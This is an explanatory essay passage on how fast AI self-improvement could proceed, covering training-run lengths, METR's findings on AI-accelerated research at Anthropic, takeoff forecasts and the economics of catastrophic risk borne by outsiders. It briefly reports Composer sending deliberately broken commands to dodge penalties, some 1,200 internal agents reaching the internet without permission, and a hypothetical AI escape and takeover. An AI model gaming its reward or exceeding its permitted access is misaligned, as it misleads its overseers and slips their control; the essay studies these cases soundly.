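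Ord warns that even a steady tenfold speed-up could be dangerous, because it would bring a decade of human-paced progress every year. Over a 60-hour weekend, it would bring 25 days' worth. To fit a decade into that weekend, research would have to move nearly 1,500 times as fast as it does with humans alone.

### From chip factories to software changes

The slowest rounds of self-improvement involve hardware. Ord estimates that designing a successor to EUV lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, takes decades. Designing a better chip for existing factories is quicker, but someone still has to manufacture it. According to Epoch AI, computing power per dollar has been growing 1.35-fold a year, while AI algorithms have become three times as efficient each year. At those rates, hardware improves by 0.2 per cent over a weekend and algorithms by 0.8 per cent.

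Full training runs, in which a company builds a new model from scratch, usually take months. Epoch AI lists 95 days for GPT-4, 89 for the largest Llama 3.1 and 90 for Grok 3. The newest model in the list, EXAONE 4.0 from July 2025, took 133 days. The weekend scenario requires shorter runs, but Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects this growth to stop at around nine months, because a company planning a longer run would do better to wait and start with improved algorithms and chips.

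The training run is also only the last part of the round. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* explains that companies first run experiments at various scales, generate artificial training data and train models they never release.

These long rounds can produce large gains. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines how well 13 of OpenAI's models predict unseen material from the company's own code. Their measured prediction error has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. But OpenAI trained the models over about four years, or roughly one every four months on average.

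A company could train a smaller model much faster. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do 23 GPT-4-scale runs in a month. If a single run could use the whole site efficiently, it would take about 31 hours. In that case, the weekend team could train a model the size of GPT-4, which dates from 2023, with more than a day to spare.

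More efficient algorithms could also shorten training runs. According to Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the company matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the computation. With that saving, a 90-day run would take about 43 hours on the same chips. But if a team used the whole saving to finish sooner, the new model would be no more capable than the old one. To get a better model by Monday, the team would have to use some of the saving to improve capability and still finish in time.

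### Improving a model without rebuilding it

Companies can also train an existing model further, usually with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this teaches models skills such as writing code and solving science problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

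If those are points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the 22-point difference equals about five doublings of software efficiency, or a thirtyfold gain. OpenAI released o3 eleven months after GPT-4o and also worked out the method during that time, so the gain is less alarming than it would be if it had taken one weekend.

Much shorter rounds of further training already exist. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the coding company Cursor can release an improved version of its Composer model every five hours. In each round, Cursor collects billions of tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, from people's use of the current version. It then turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model, and checks that the new version isn't worse.

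The improvements are small. In tests on users, about 2.3 per cent more of Composer's edits stayed in their code, users sent 3.1 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies, and response delays fell by about 10 per cent. Twelve five-hour rounds fit into a weekend. If each round increased the share of lasting edits by 2.3 per cent, the total increase would be 31 per cent. That assumption is generous, because the published gain may have taken more than one round.

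These rounds could also become longer as AI improves, because a system can't learn from the outcome of a task until the task is finished. Composer's users now react to a suggested edit within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect AI agents to work on longer tasks in the background, with people returning every few hours or less often.

Testing takes up part of the five hours, and a careless team could skip it. Composer once learned to send deliberately broken commands when it was likely to fail at a task, because Cursor discarded those cases instead of penalising them. Cursor had to change its training to stop this. In an unattended weekend of self-improvement, a trick like that could pass from one version to the next. Liu and colleagues also note that better systems may take more resources to check, and that a large gain in one round doesn't necessarily shorten the next.

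The fastest rounds of self-improvement change only the software around the model, such as its instructions, its tools or the way it stores notes. Ord estimates that each round takes seconds, so many thousands could fit into a weekend. But he expects the gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

AI agents have already done research for about as long as a weekend. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) describes an agent that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left running for two days to improve the training of a small language model. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Together, they cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11 per cent. The agent worked on only 630 lines of code, and the model it was improving was much smaller than its own, so the agent was no better at research afterwards.

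In *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, Prime Intellect set 18 models to improve the training of NanoGPT, the small model that METR also used in its test. Anthropic's Opus 5 closed 54 per cent of the gap to the human record in 2.9 days, and its Fable 5 closed 82 per cent in 8.7 days. The published scores imply that Fable 5 had closed about 41 per cent after the first 24 hours, so it took more than another week to close about as much again.

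Rounds of self-improvement short enough to fit into a weekend have so far produced modest gains, and the very large gains have taken months. A new way of learning could change that, so Byrnes's argument about brain-like AI is relevant here. But even his quickest route to superintelligence, a single training run, takes a couple of weeks.

### Whether retraining blocks an explosion

*Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note from the Oxford research institute Forethought, concludes that the long training runs needed to retrain models would slow an intelligence explosion without preventing it.

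More efficient software can shorten training as well as make models smarter. By Forethought's median estimate, software must double in efficiency about five times before software research goes twice as fast. To make the whole cycle twice as fast, the laboratory must also halve its training time. It can do this with a sixth doubling, by training an equally capable model with half as much computation. Because the laboratory needs six doublings instead of five, the acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer.

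Retraining matters more in extreme cases. If one doubling of efficiency would double the pace without retraining, the laboratory needs two doublings with it. The estimate also assumes that companies gradually shorten their training runs as AI takes over research and can spread each run across enough chips.

Forethought also modelled a more abrupt case, in which AI takes over the research before companies have shortened their training runs. At that point, software is improving about ten times as fast as it was in 2025. The model calculates the time from full automation until ability becomes infinite, which stands in for some real limit.

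| Software doublings needed to double the pace of research | No retraining | First training run takes 100 days | First training run takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs have already shortened to a month or less, or improvements that need no retraining turn out to be large. Even the fastest case in the table, which has no retraining, takes about sixteen times as long as the 60-hour weekend.

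However, when growth heads toward infinity, most of it happens at the very end. In Forethought's model, an intelligence explosion that took 16 months would make more progress in its last weekend, about 60 hours, than in all the months before. Forethought gets this result because its model retrains the AI continuously, with no minimum time for a round. If each round took at least a week, at most one could end during the last weekend. The team would also have been watching its system improve for over a year by then, so the experiment would not have begun that Friday.

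Davidson and Houlden's forecast also suggests a timescale longer than a weekend. They think an explosion would probably compress more than three years' progress into less than one, and might compress more than ten. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* illustrates three years' progress using the recent trend in efficiency. If the number of AI workers that a given set of chips can run triples each year, three years' progress turns 10 million workers into 270 million, and they would be smarter too. Ten years' progress would multiply the number almost 60,000-fold. Even that growth, spread evenly over a year, would add only about 8 per cent per weekend.

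80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, writes that early discussions considered an intelligence explosion that would happen literally overnight, but that "today few people think that's plausible". The reason it gives is that experiments and training runs take time, though it has no figures for how many people hold this view. It takes seriously an explosion lasting months, and says people who expect a fast takeoff typically imagine one lasting three to twelve months.

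That judgement depends on how long each round of improvement takes inside the leading companies, which outsiders mostly can't see. Ord suggests requiring the companies to report their generation times, especially for the first stage of training and for reinforcement learning. If rounds shrank from months to days and still brought gains as large, a dangerous amount of self-improvement in one weekend would become much more plausible.

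## What AI companies' own research showed by late 2026

Two publications in the autumn of 2026 gave outsiders a partial view of research inside the leading AI companies. In September, Chan and colleagues compiled figures the companies had released about their own work. In November, METR published its staff's findings from eleven weeks at Anthropic. AI was doing a large part of the research, but it's harder to tell how much this sped up the research.

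### From 1 per cent to 26 per cent

In January 2025, AI wrote a few per cent of the code that Anthropic approved for use, and by May 2026 it wrote more than 80 per cent. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, takes these figures from Chan and colleagues, who include Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, writing in a personal capacity. Research also involves choosing experiments and judging results, so Chan and colleagues also give the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision, which rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

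Two measurements five months apart can support very different forecasts. If the share kept rising by five percentage points a month, it would reach 51 per cent in January 2027. If it instead followed the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies, with the odds multiplying as fast as they did from March to August, it would reach 92 per cent by the same month.

Chan and colleagues are more cautious. They write that by mid-2028 AI might be able to carry out some research projects that take people months, and they call this a tentative extrapolation. That date fits the trend in METR's time horizon, which doubles about every 131 days. At that rate, a system that can do a day's work in September 2026 could do a month's work about 19 months later, in spring 2028.

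Even if AI did its 26 per cent of the work instantly, research would go only 1.35 times as fast unless something also sped up the other 74 per cent. AI does help with most of that 74 per cent. By August, people and AI were working closely together on more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's research, according to a Chinese account of the paper, DeepTech深科技's *AI一年进展或压缩到五周，辛顿、 Bengio等22位顶尖学者联名警告* (2026). It also reports that in OpenAI's research division, AI agents were working about 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Nobody has published how much an agent gets done in a day compared with a person.

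Anthropic has also reported large gains on its internal tests. On its hardest and vaguest coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76 per cent of the time in May 2026, up from 26 per cent six months earlier. In another test, each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The original code presumably had a lot of room for improvement. METR's agents stopped making much progress far sooner when they worked on NanoGPT, which people had already competed to improve. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody had audited Anthropic's figures, which came out days after the company filed to go public.

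### Whether more output means faster research

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as much code a day as they had before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The company surveyed 130 employees in March, and their median estimate was that Mythos Preview multiplied their output by four. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower.

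In one natural interpretation, described in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a fourfold productivity gain means the AI is worth as much to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings, without any AI. Redwood thought in April 2026 that such a gain was very unlikely.

People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced open-source programmers took 19 per cent longer to finish tasks when they used AI. In a follow-up late that year, some of the same programmers took 18 per cent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4 per cent less. Both later results were compatible with no effect. But METR (2026) thinks that AI probably did speed people up by then, and that the follow-up missed programmers and tasks that AI helped most.

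In a separate survey, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had increased the value of their work. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the earlier experiment.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks directly at the speed of progress instead of asking people how productive they feel. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free AI use for the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as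 Fast* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It added that it wouldn't be surprising if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined test score that Cunningham and colleagues used to measure capability. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

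Other ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than its rivals do.

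The estimate also depends partly on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that with public models alone, one can still argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The internal models make that argument much harder to defend. The tests are also becoming less informative because models now do so well on them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities AI needs for research are getting harder to measure even in public models.

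METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more when it began in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It sees no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

But METR found that AI working entirely on its own couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life" that this might soon change. So AI can help a large company go twice as fast and still be unable to run the unattended experiment in the weekend scenario.

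### Evidence outsiders can't check

Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and describe some of what was removed, but outsiders can't check its reasons for attributing so much of the acceleration to AI or whether it overlooked a bottleneck.

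METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that its criticism of redactions could affect the access companies give it in future.

Anthropic had reasons to lean either high or low when estimating its rate of progress. Fast progress appeals to investors, but the company's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, if AI is plausibly the cause. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. The public version described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, although Anthropic thought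 its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so it makes little sense to treat the threshold as a precise line. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

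### Ten times the work for twice the progress

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates this productivity gain at about tenfold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in METR's project at Anthropic.

Progress in AI comes from better software and more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while compute still contributes one, software must contribute three, so it has to improve three times as fast. If software used to contribute two units for every one from compute, it would have to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra allows that AI's true contribution may be smaller, and uses a range of two to three.

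Better software in turn requires both labour and experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which they matter equally:

speed of software progress ∝ √(research labour × compute for experiments)

With the same amount of compute, doubling the speed takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. The faster pace also uses up easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep growing just to maintain that pace. Cotra therefore estimates that labour would have to increase roughly tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold from the models they use internally.

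Cotra's figure means that each researcher gets ten days' work done in a day. That is more than a team of ten would usually add, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. The company as a whole still makes progress only twice as fast, as one would expect if experiments and training hold it back.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks that AI deserves less of the credit. A company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas to test has a strong incentive to use more compute for testing them. Tadepalli uses a model much like Cotra's but with slightly more weight on labour:

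speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute for experiments^0.45

In this model, progress two and a half times as fast requires 5.3 times as much labour if compute stays the same. If labour and compute grow together, it requires only two and a half times as much of each. Allowing for the extra compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. This doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, because compute for experiments is a different quantity. The same adjustment would also lower Cotra's tenfold estimate, which assumes that compute didn't start growing faster.

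If Tadepalli is right, the record at Anthropic is less informative about what an AI could do over a weekend, when its compute would be fixed.

### Five days of progress in a weekend

The 60 hours from Friday evening to Monday morning yield five days' worth of progress at twice the old pace and seven and a half at three times.

The acceleration could compound, though. Suppose, for illustration, that the pace of research doubles each time Anthropic makes as much progress as used to take two years. If research is already going at twice the old pace, the next doubling takes a year, the one after that six months, and the third three months. After five doublings, which take a little under two years, research is going 64 times as fast as it used to, and a weekend brings 160 days' worth of progress at the old pace. Cotra's naive extrapolation is faster still and leads to superintelligence within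 a year.

This kind of extrapolation holds only if companies keep shortening each round of improvement. At 64 times the old pace, a three-month training run would have to produce what used to be sixteen years of progress. If that were impossible, research would slow down until the company found a way to train models faster or improve them without retraining from scratch.

Chan and colleagues reach "years into months" by a different argument. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI. If AI reached the level of expert researchers and cost about as much to run as it does today, one leading company's existing computers could do the work of millions of such researchers. Each improvement would then enlarge this workforce or make it more capable. They calculate that progress would become ten times faster about a year and a half after AI had taken over all of the research, so three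 years' progress would take under four months.

Their calculation also assumes that returns to research stay high and that no new obstacles appear. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reports that they consider an explosion far from certain because of limits on compute, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns and long training runs. If AI took over all the research in the middle of 2028 and their other assumptions held, the pace would reach ten times today's around the end of 2029. The people involved would have more than a year of increasingly fast research in which to notice what was happening.

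### One company or several

METR measured progress at one company, Anthropic, but OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its own systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. This makes it less likely that one team will have AI researchers while everyone else still relies on people.

Even a short lead becomes more valuable as research speeds up. Suppose Anthropic's rivals follow the same path three months behind it. When Anthropic's pace doubles, they are still three months behind, but those three months now contain as much progress as six months did before. If the rivals never sped up, Anthropic's lead would grow each year by a year of progress at the old pace. Chan and colleagues worry that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead into a decisive one.

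Much depends on whether companies share the models that speed up their research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. They asked how AI might automate AI research, what companies would do with AI that could do so, and what risks and rules the researchers had in mind. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

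Of the 20 who gave a clear opinion on whether companies would release such AI, ten expected companies to keep it to themselves, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on circumstances such as government intervention or a company's culture. The most common argument for secrecy was that releasing the AI would help competitors. Many also mentioned that a company has limited compute and might earn more by using it for research than by selling it to customers. One participant guessed that $100,000 of compute might do work that would cost $1 million in researchers' salaries.

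The founder of a start-up pointed out that AI companies must keep raising money, perhaps $20 billion a year, and need growing sales to persuade investors. The leading companies have so far met this need by selling one model while using a better one themselves. If the best research AI becomes too valuable to sell, the public could lose its best indication of how far ahead the leaders are.

Twenty of the 25 participants named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Their views may not be typical of AI researchers. Field and colleagues used papers and workshops on related subjects, personal contacts and participants' recommendations to find the 182 people they invited, and people worried about the subject may have been more willing to talk about it.

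The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading companies. The companies' researchers could see systems that the academics couldn't, but they had also chosen to work for companies that expect AI to become very powerful. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a similar division between people who see the beginning of Good's feedback loop and people who see another useful tool, like the spreadsheet. METR's results have since made it harder to see AI as just another useful tool, though they don't show that the acceleration will continue.

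### What a small team would be up against

Running millions of AI researchers takes a leading company's computers. A team with a thousandth as much compute could run thousands of them, about as many as the people now working on the most advanced AI. That would be an extraordinary research group by present standards, but it would compete with millions of equally good researchers at a single large company. To win, the small team would need AI that was far better or used far less compute, which is what Byrnes expects from a brain-like algorithm.

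The figures from OpenAI and Anthropic come from companies with large research staffs and enormous data centres, so they are almost no evidence about whether such an algorithm exists. But they make the original picture of an obscure team less plausible for AI of the present kind. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, loosely estimates that the companies use their own AI with about 10,000 times as much compute as the public does. So a team in a basement could have access to the same model and still do far less research with it.

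However, a large company can lose control of its AI. Chan and colleagues cite the Hugging Face incident, in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents reached the internet without permission. These agents got out without the superintelligence that lets the AI escape on Sunday in the weekend scenario.

### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's findings surprised some of AI's closest observers. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. Several forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier after METR published.

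*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, who had argued against Yudkowsky that takeoff would be gradual, now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. He wants companies to pause until they are much better at making AI safe and secure.

Part of Christiano's older view still holds after this change. He expected powerful AI to grow out of a large industry that already sold useful AI, and it has. But he also expected world output to double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. World output is still growing far too slowly to double in four years, so if AI took over within the next year, that forecast would almost certainly be wrong. The world would have gone from fairly ordinary economic growth to a takeover with little in between, much as Yudkowsky predicted.

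The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has also moved its forecasts much earlier. It distinguishes between an AI that can take over AI research and one that could automate all white-collar work, and expects the first to help produce the second quickly. Mowshowitz thinks an AI that can take over AI research is somewhat less likely than not to arrive in 2027, and says he disagrees with the project, which is more confident.

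Mowshowitz also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Leaders at the companies had already made similar predictions. According to Lermen (2026), Pachocki expects a fully automated research system by 2028, and Clark gave a 60 per cent chance of AI research without any human involvement by the end of 2028. Both know far more about their companies' systems than outsiders do, and both have a stake in their companies' success.

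Ege Erdil, one of the researchers who estimated the returns in computer chess, expects a longer wait, and Mowshowitz acknowledges that many others are sceptical.

These people disagree about when AI will take over research, but their forecasts mostly don't address how many hours a takeoff would last. Mowshowitz remarks that self-improvement won't begin at 8:52 on a particular Tuesday. The companies' own figures also show no obvious point at which a takeoff began. AI took over more of the work month by month, while the people in charge kept deciding to continue.

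## The risk to outsiders as a cost the team does not pay

The people who decide to continue such an experiment expect to gain from it. If they lose control of the result, most of those who suffer will be people they have never met. The case for calling the weekend scenario a local market failure starts from this mismatch and has four premises:

1. If the experiment succeeds, the team captures much of the gain.
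2. If it goes badly wrong, nearly all the harm falls on other people.
3. The team can lose no more than it owns.
4. The people at risk can't bargain with the team to make it stop or wait.

If all four premises hold, a team that cares only about its own profit will run experiments that are bad for the world as a whole, even if it has no rivals. The third premise matters because it limits any later punishment. Shareholders can't lose more than they invested, and a court can't collect more than the company has.

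### What the gamble is worth to each side

Suppose the team makes $100 billion if the experiment succeeds and loses $50 billion, everything it owns, if the experiment ends in disaster. Let p be the chance of disaster. The team's average profit, in billions of dollars, is

100(1 − p) − 50p

which is above zero as long as p is below two thirds. A team that cared only about average profit would therefore go ahead with a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

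Now count everybody. Suppose success is worth $10 trillion to society, including the team's share, and disaster kills all 8 billion people. If each life is worth $1 million, the loss is $8,000 trillion. In trillions of dollars, society's average gain is

10(1 − p) − 8,000p

which is above zero only if p is below about 0.12 per cent, or one in 800. (The team's own $50 billion is too small to affect this.) With a 1 per cent risk, the team expects to make $98.5 billion while the world expects to lose about $70 trillion.

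These figures are invented, and some of the conclusions depend on them. In each case the threshold is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, so readers can easily recalculate it with other figures.

| Change to the example | Highest risk worth taking for the team | Highest risk worth taking for society |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 0.12% |
| The team has only $5 billion to lose | 95% | 0.12% |
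| Each life is worth $10 million | 67% | 0.012% |
| Success is worth $1,000 trillion to society | 67% | 11% |
| Success is worth $20,000 trillion to society | 67% | 71% |

The exact thresholds clearly change with the assumptions. The gap between them remains under large changes, but it reverses in the last row, where the team is slightly too cautious. That row assumes success is worth $2.5 million to each person alive, more than twice the value the example places on a life. That value sounds absurd for an ordinary invention, but less so for one that might cure ageing.

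The general rule is that the team takes too much risk if its share of the gain is larger than its share of the loss. In the original example, it gets 1 per cent of the gain and bears less than a thousandth of 1 per cent of the loss. So the first premise is stronger than it needs to be, because the team doesn't have to capture much of the gain. The rule also explains why some companies are too careful. A vaccine maker that earns only a small fraction of what its vaccine is worth to patients may never sell it if one lawsuit could ruin the company.

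By the same figures, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth $1.5 billion to the team and about $80 trillion to society. The team therefore has no financial reason to spend $2 billion on a safety measure that would achieve that cut.

### Why outsiders can't buy the team off

Economists' standard reply to arguments like this one comes from Ronald Coase, who pointed out that people can often settle an externality among themselves if everyone's rights are clear and bargaining costs are low. In the example with a 1 per cent risk, paying the team not to run the experiment looks well worthwhile. The average person's expected loss from the experiment is about $8,760, even after counting the possible benefits, while each person would have to pay only $12.31 to match the team's expected profit.

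Nobody can arrange this deal, though. The 8 billion people would have to know about the experiment, which the team keeps secret, and agree on how dangerous it is. Each could refuse to pay and hope the others would cover the difference. If they did pay, a second team could announce an experiment and ask for its own $98.5 billion.

Giving outsiders a legal right to safety, so that the team has to buy their consent, doesn't help much either. The team would need the consent of 8 billion people. It couldn't compensate them afterwards, both because it doesn't have $8,000 trillion and because they would be dead. Coasean bargaining also requires someone to enforce the deal, and a reader of the economist James Miller's *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* (2024) pointed out that an AI takeover could crush the governments that enforce property rights.

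Miller, who wrote a textbook on free-market economics, borrows an example from Adam Smith to explain why the team might give strangers so little weight. In Miller's version, you are cooking when the television reports that an earthquake has killed 100,000 people in a country you barely know, and in your distraction you cut off the tip of your little finger. Miller's students admit that if they phoned their mothers afterwards, they would talk about the finger.

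Markets usually work even when people are selfish, since a baker who cares only about money still has to make bread that people want. They work less well in Miller's example of a noisy bakery, which he makes harder in stages. If the bakery pollutes a whole city, there are too many victims to negotiate, but the city's government can measure the air and set limits. If the pollution spreads around the world, governments have to agree with one another. If the harm comes decades later, politicians have little reason to act now. In the last stage, people can't agree on whether the pollution is harmful at all, and Miller thinks this is the situation with AI.

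Much of Miller's argument, however, is about competition. He describes companies that keep going because their rivals would overtake them if they stopped, even if everyone involved understood the danger. He tentatively suggests letting AI companies collude to slow down, which might help with a race but would do nothing about a careless team that had no rivals.

The comparison with pollution also fails because a government couldn't set a charge for the experiment's risk by trial and error. A factory's smoke does a little harm every day, so a government can measure it, charge for each tonne, and raise the charge if the air is still dirty. The weekend experiment would probably do no harm, but any harm it did might come all at once. The government couldn't tell from a run of safe experiments whether the risk had been one in a thousand or one in ten million, and it couldn't correct the charge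 after the first disaster.

### Why governments may do too little

Andrew Leigh, an economist and minister in the Australian government, gave a lecture on this problem in May 2026. In the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), Leigh gives five reasons why societies spend too little on preventing their own extinction:

- Future generations have the most at stake, but they can't vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue.
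- Each country benefits from the others' precautions and can hope that they will pay.
- Companies earn more from making a technology powerful than from making it safe, because much of the benefit of safety work goes to rivals and to people not yet born.
- Nobody has good data on the danger. About one house in 300 catches fire each year, so insurers know what to charge, but there is no such record for extinction.
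- A government that prevents a disaster has nothing to show voters.

Only the reason about companies closely matches a local market failure. The reason about countries describes a coordination failure, and the lack of data could lead even a well-meaning team to make a mistake. Counting future generations would make the externality larger. If nine future lives were at stake for every person alive now, and they counted equally, society's threshold in the example would fall from 0.12 per cent to 0.012 per cent. Some philosophers deny that people who never come to exist have lost anything, and on their view the threshold would not change. Leigh notes that the case for spending much more on safety doesn't depend on settling this question.

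### How much risk society should accept

Charles Jones, whose growth model underlies much of the work on self-improvement, has tried to estimate society's side of the calculation more carefully. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a planner who counts everyone's welfare and has an AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everybody. Each year, the planner should keep using the AI as long as

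chance of extinction × value of a year of life ≤ economic growth

where the value of a year of life is measured in years of consumption. For an average American it is about six, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a person consumes around $40,000 a year. Suppose the AI brings 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent risk of extinction each year. The risk then costs the equivalent of 6 per cent of a year's consumption, so the growth is worth it. If the risk is 2 per cent, the cost is 12 per cent, and the planner should switch the AI off immediately. Jones made up both risks for illustration.

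As people get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the planner may eventually stop even if the risk stays at 1 per cent. The timing depends on how quickly extra money loses its value, which economists represent by γ (gamma). If γ is 1, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, making everyone 55 times richer and accepting a total extinction risk of one in three. If γ is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when people are 57 per cent richer and the total risk is 4 per cent.

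Jones also works out the largest single risk that would be worth taking to get the AI's benefits permanently.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies little risk of death, because money can add only so much to a life. Longer lives justify more risk because they are the same kind of thing as the lives at risk, and halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk to more than a quarter. All these limits are far above the 0.12 per cent in the invented example, partly because $10 trillion is only $1,250 a person, much less than decades of 10 per cent growth would be worth.

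In this model, Jones asks what would be best if a planner weighed all the gains and losses together, a job nobody at an AI company has. In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) argues that AI companies' actions have enormous externalities and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

That paper assumes that AI will be developed and estimates what safety is worth. American government agencies typically value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. For 340 million Americans, that comes to $34 trillion. The team in the example would pay at most $1.5 billion to avoid the same risk.

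Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, Jones finds that the best level of safety spending averages 8.1 per cent of national income a year, even with no weight given to future generations. But in a third of the simulations the best amount is zero, because the risk is tiny or the spending does too little to reduce it. So the case for making AI companies pay more for safety depends on whether there is effective safety work to fund.

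### If the team would die too

The obvious objection is that the team shares the danger with everyone else. Unlike a factory owner, who can move upwind of the smoke, the researchers could not escape a hostile superintelligence. If they would die along with the outsiders, they already have the strongest possible reason to be careful.

If the team has 100 members and each life is worth $10 million, counting their lives adds $1 billion to the $50 billion the team could lose. This lowers the team's threshold only slightly, from 66.7 to 66.2 per cent.

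But this misuses the $10 million figure, which economists derive from small risks. If people will pay $10,000 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, the implied value of a life is $10 million, but it doesn't follow that anyone would accept certain death for that sum. The price people demand rises steeply as the risk grows, and many would refuse a 50 per cent chance of death for any amount. In the example, the team would refuse a 10 per cent risk if each member valued their own survival at more than $8.5 billion. Their threshold would fall to society's 0.12 per cent only if each valued survival at about $800 billion.

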